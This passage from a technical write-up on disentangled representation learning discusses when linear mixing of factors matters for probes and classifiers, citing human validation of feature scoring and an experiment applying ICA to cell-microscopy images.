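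To check the method against human judgement, people did the same task for two features, one that responded to branches and one that responded to water. The language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62 across 14 images (95 percent interval 0.13 to 0.87). People found the task hard, and their average score was lower than the language model's on both features. This is only weak support for the method, because both features had obvious meanings and the method may work differently on the thousands of others.

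### When mixing does no harm

For many purposes, separating the factors is unnecessary, because fitting a linear classifier to the representation undoes any invertible linear mixing. A pure rotation also leaves the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights unchanged, so the best penalised classifier makes the same predictions before and after the rotation. Stretching does affect a penalised classifier, but the unit-length versions of DIET rule it out in theory.

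Linear probes can separate the factors if labels are available. In the example with position and size, the two probes output exactly z₁ and z₂, so their outputs form a disentangled representation. Li and colleagues' method for splitting a representation into labelled parts can also delete a concept from an image's representation or combine concepts from different images. ICA and unsupervised sparse coding are needed mainly when the factors are unlabelled or unknown.

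Eastwood and colleagues found that explicitness, or how easily a later model can use the information in a representation, was strongly correlated with performance on later tasks. This suggests that explicitness may matter more than whether each factor has its own coordinate.

The argument is weaker when labels are scarce. Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that if only a few of many coordinates matter, a classifier with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights can need far fewer examples than one whose results do not change under rotation. If an ImageNet-X concept has only a few hundred positive photographs and the representation has thousands of coordinates, giving the concept its own coordinate could therefore help a great deal. A rotation that spreads the concept over many coordinates removes this advantage.

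Mixing also matters when the later model is not linear. Decision trees, for example, split data on one coordinate at a time, so a concept spread over many coordinates takes many splits. Nelson and colleagues tested this with microscope images of cells, using a masked autoencoder and classifiers built from decision trees to detect whether a particular gene had been altered. They trained the classifiers on some laboratory plates and tested them on others, because differences between plates can easily hide the biological effect.

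For all six genes, the classifiers did best after whitening and ICA, as measured by the probability that they ranked an altered sample above an unaltered one. This probability was 0.004 to 0.025 higher with ICA than with whitening alone, and 0.023 to 0.043 higher than with whitening followed by a random rotation.
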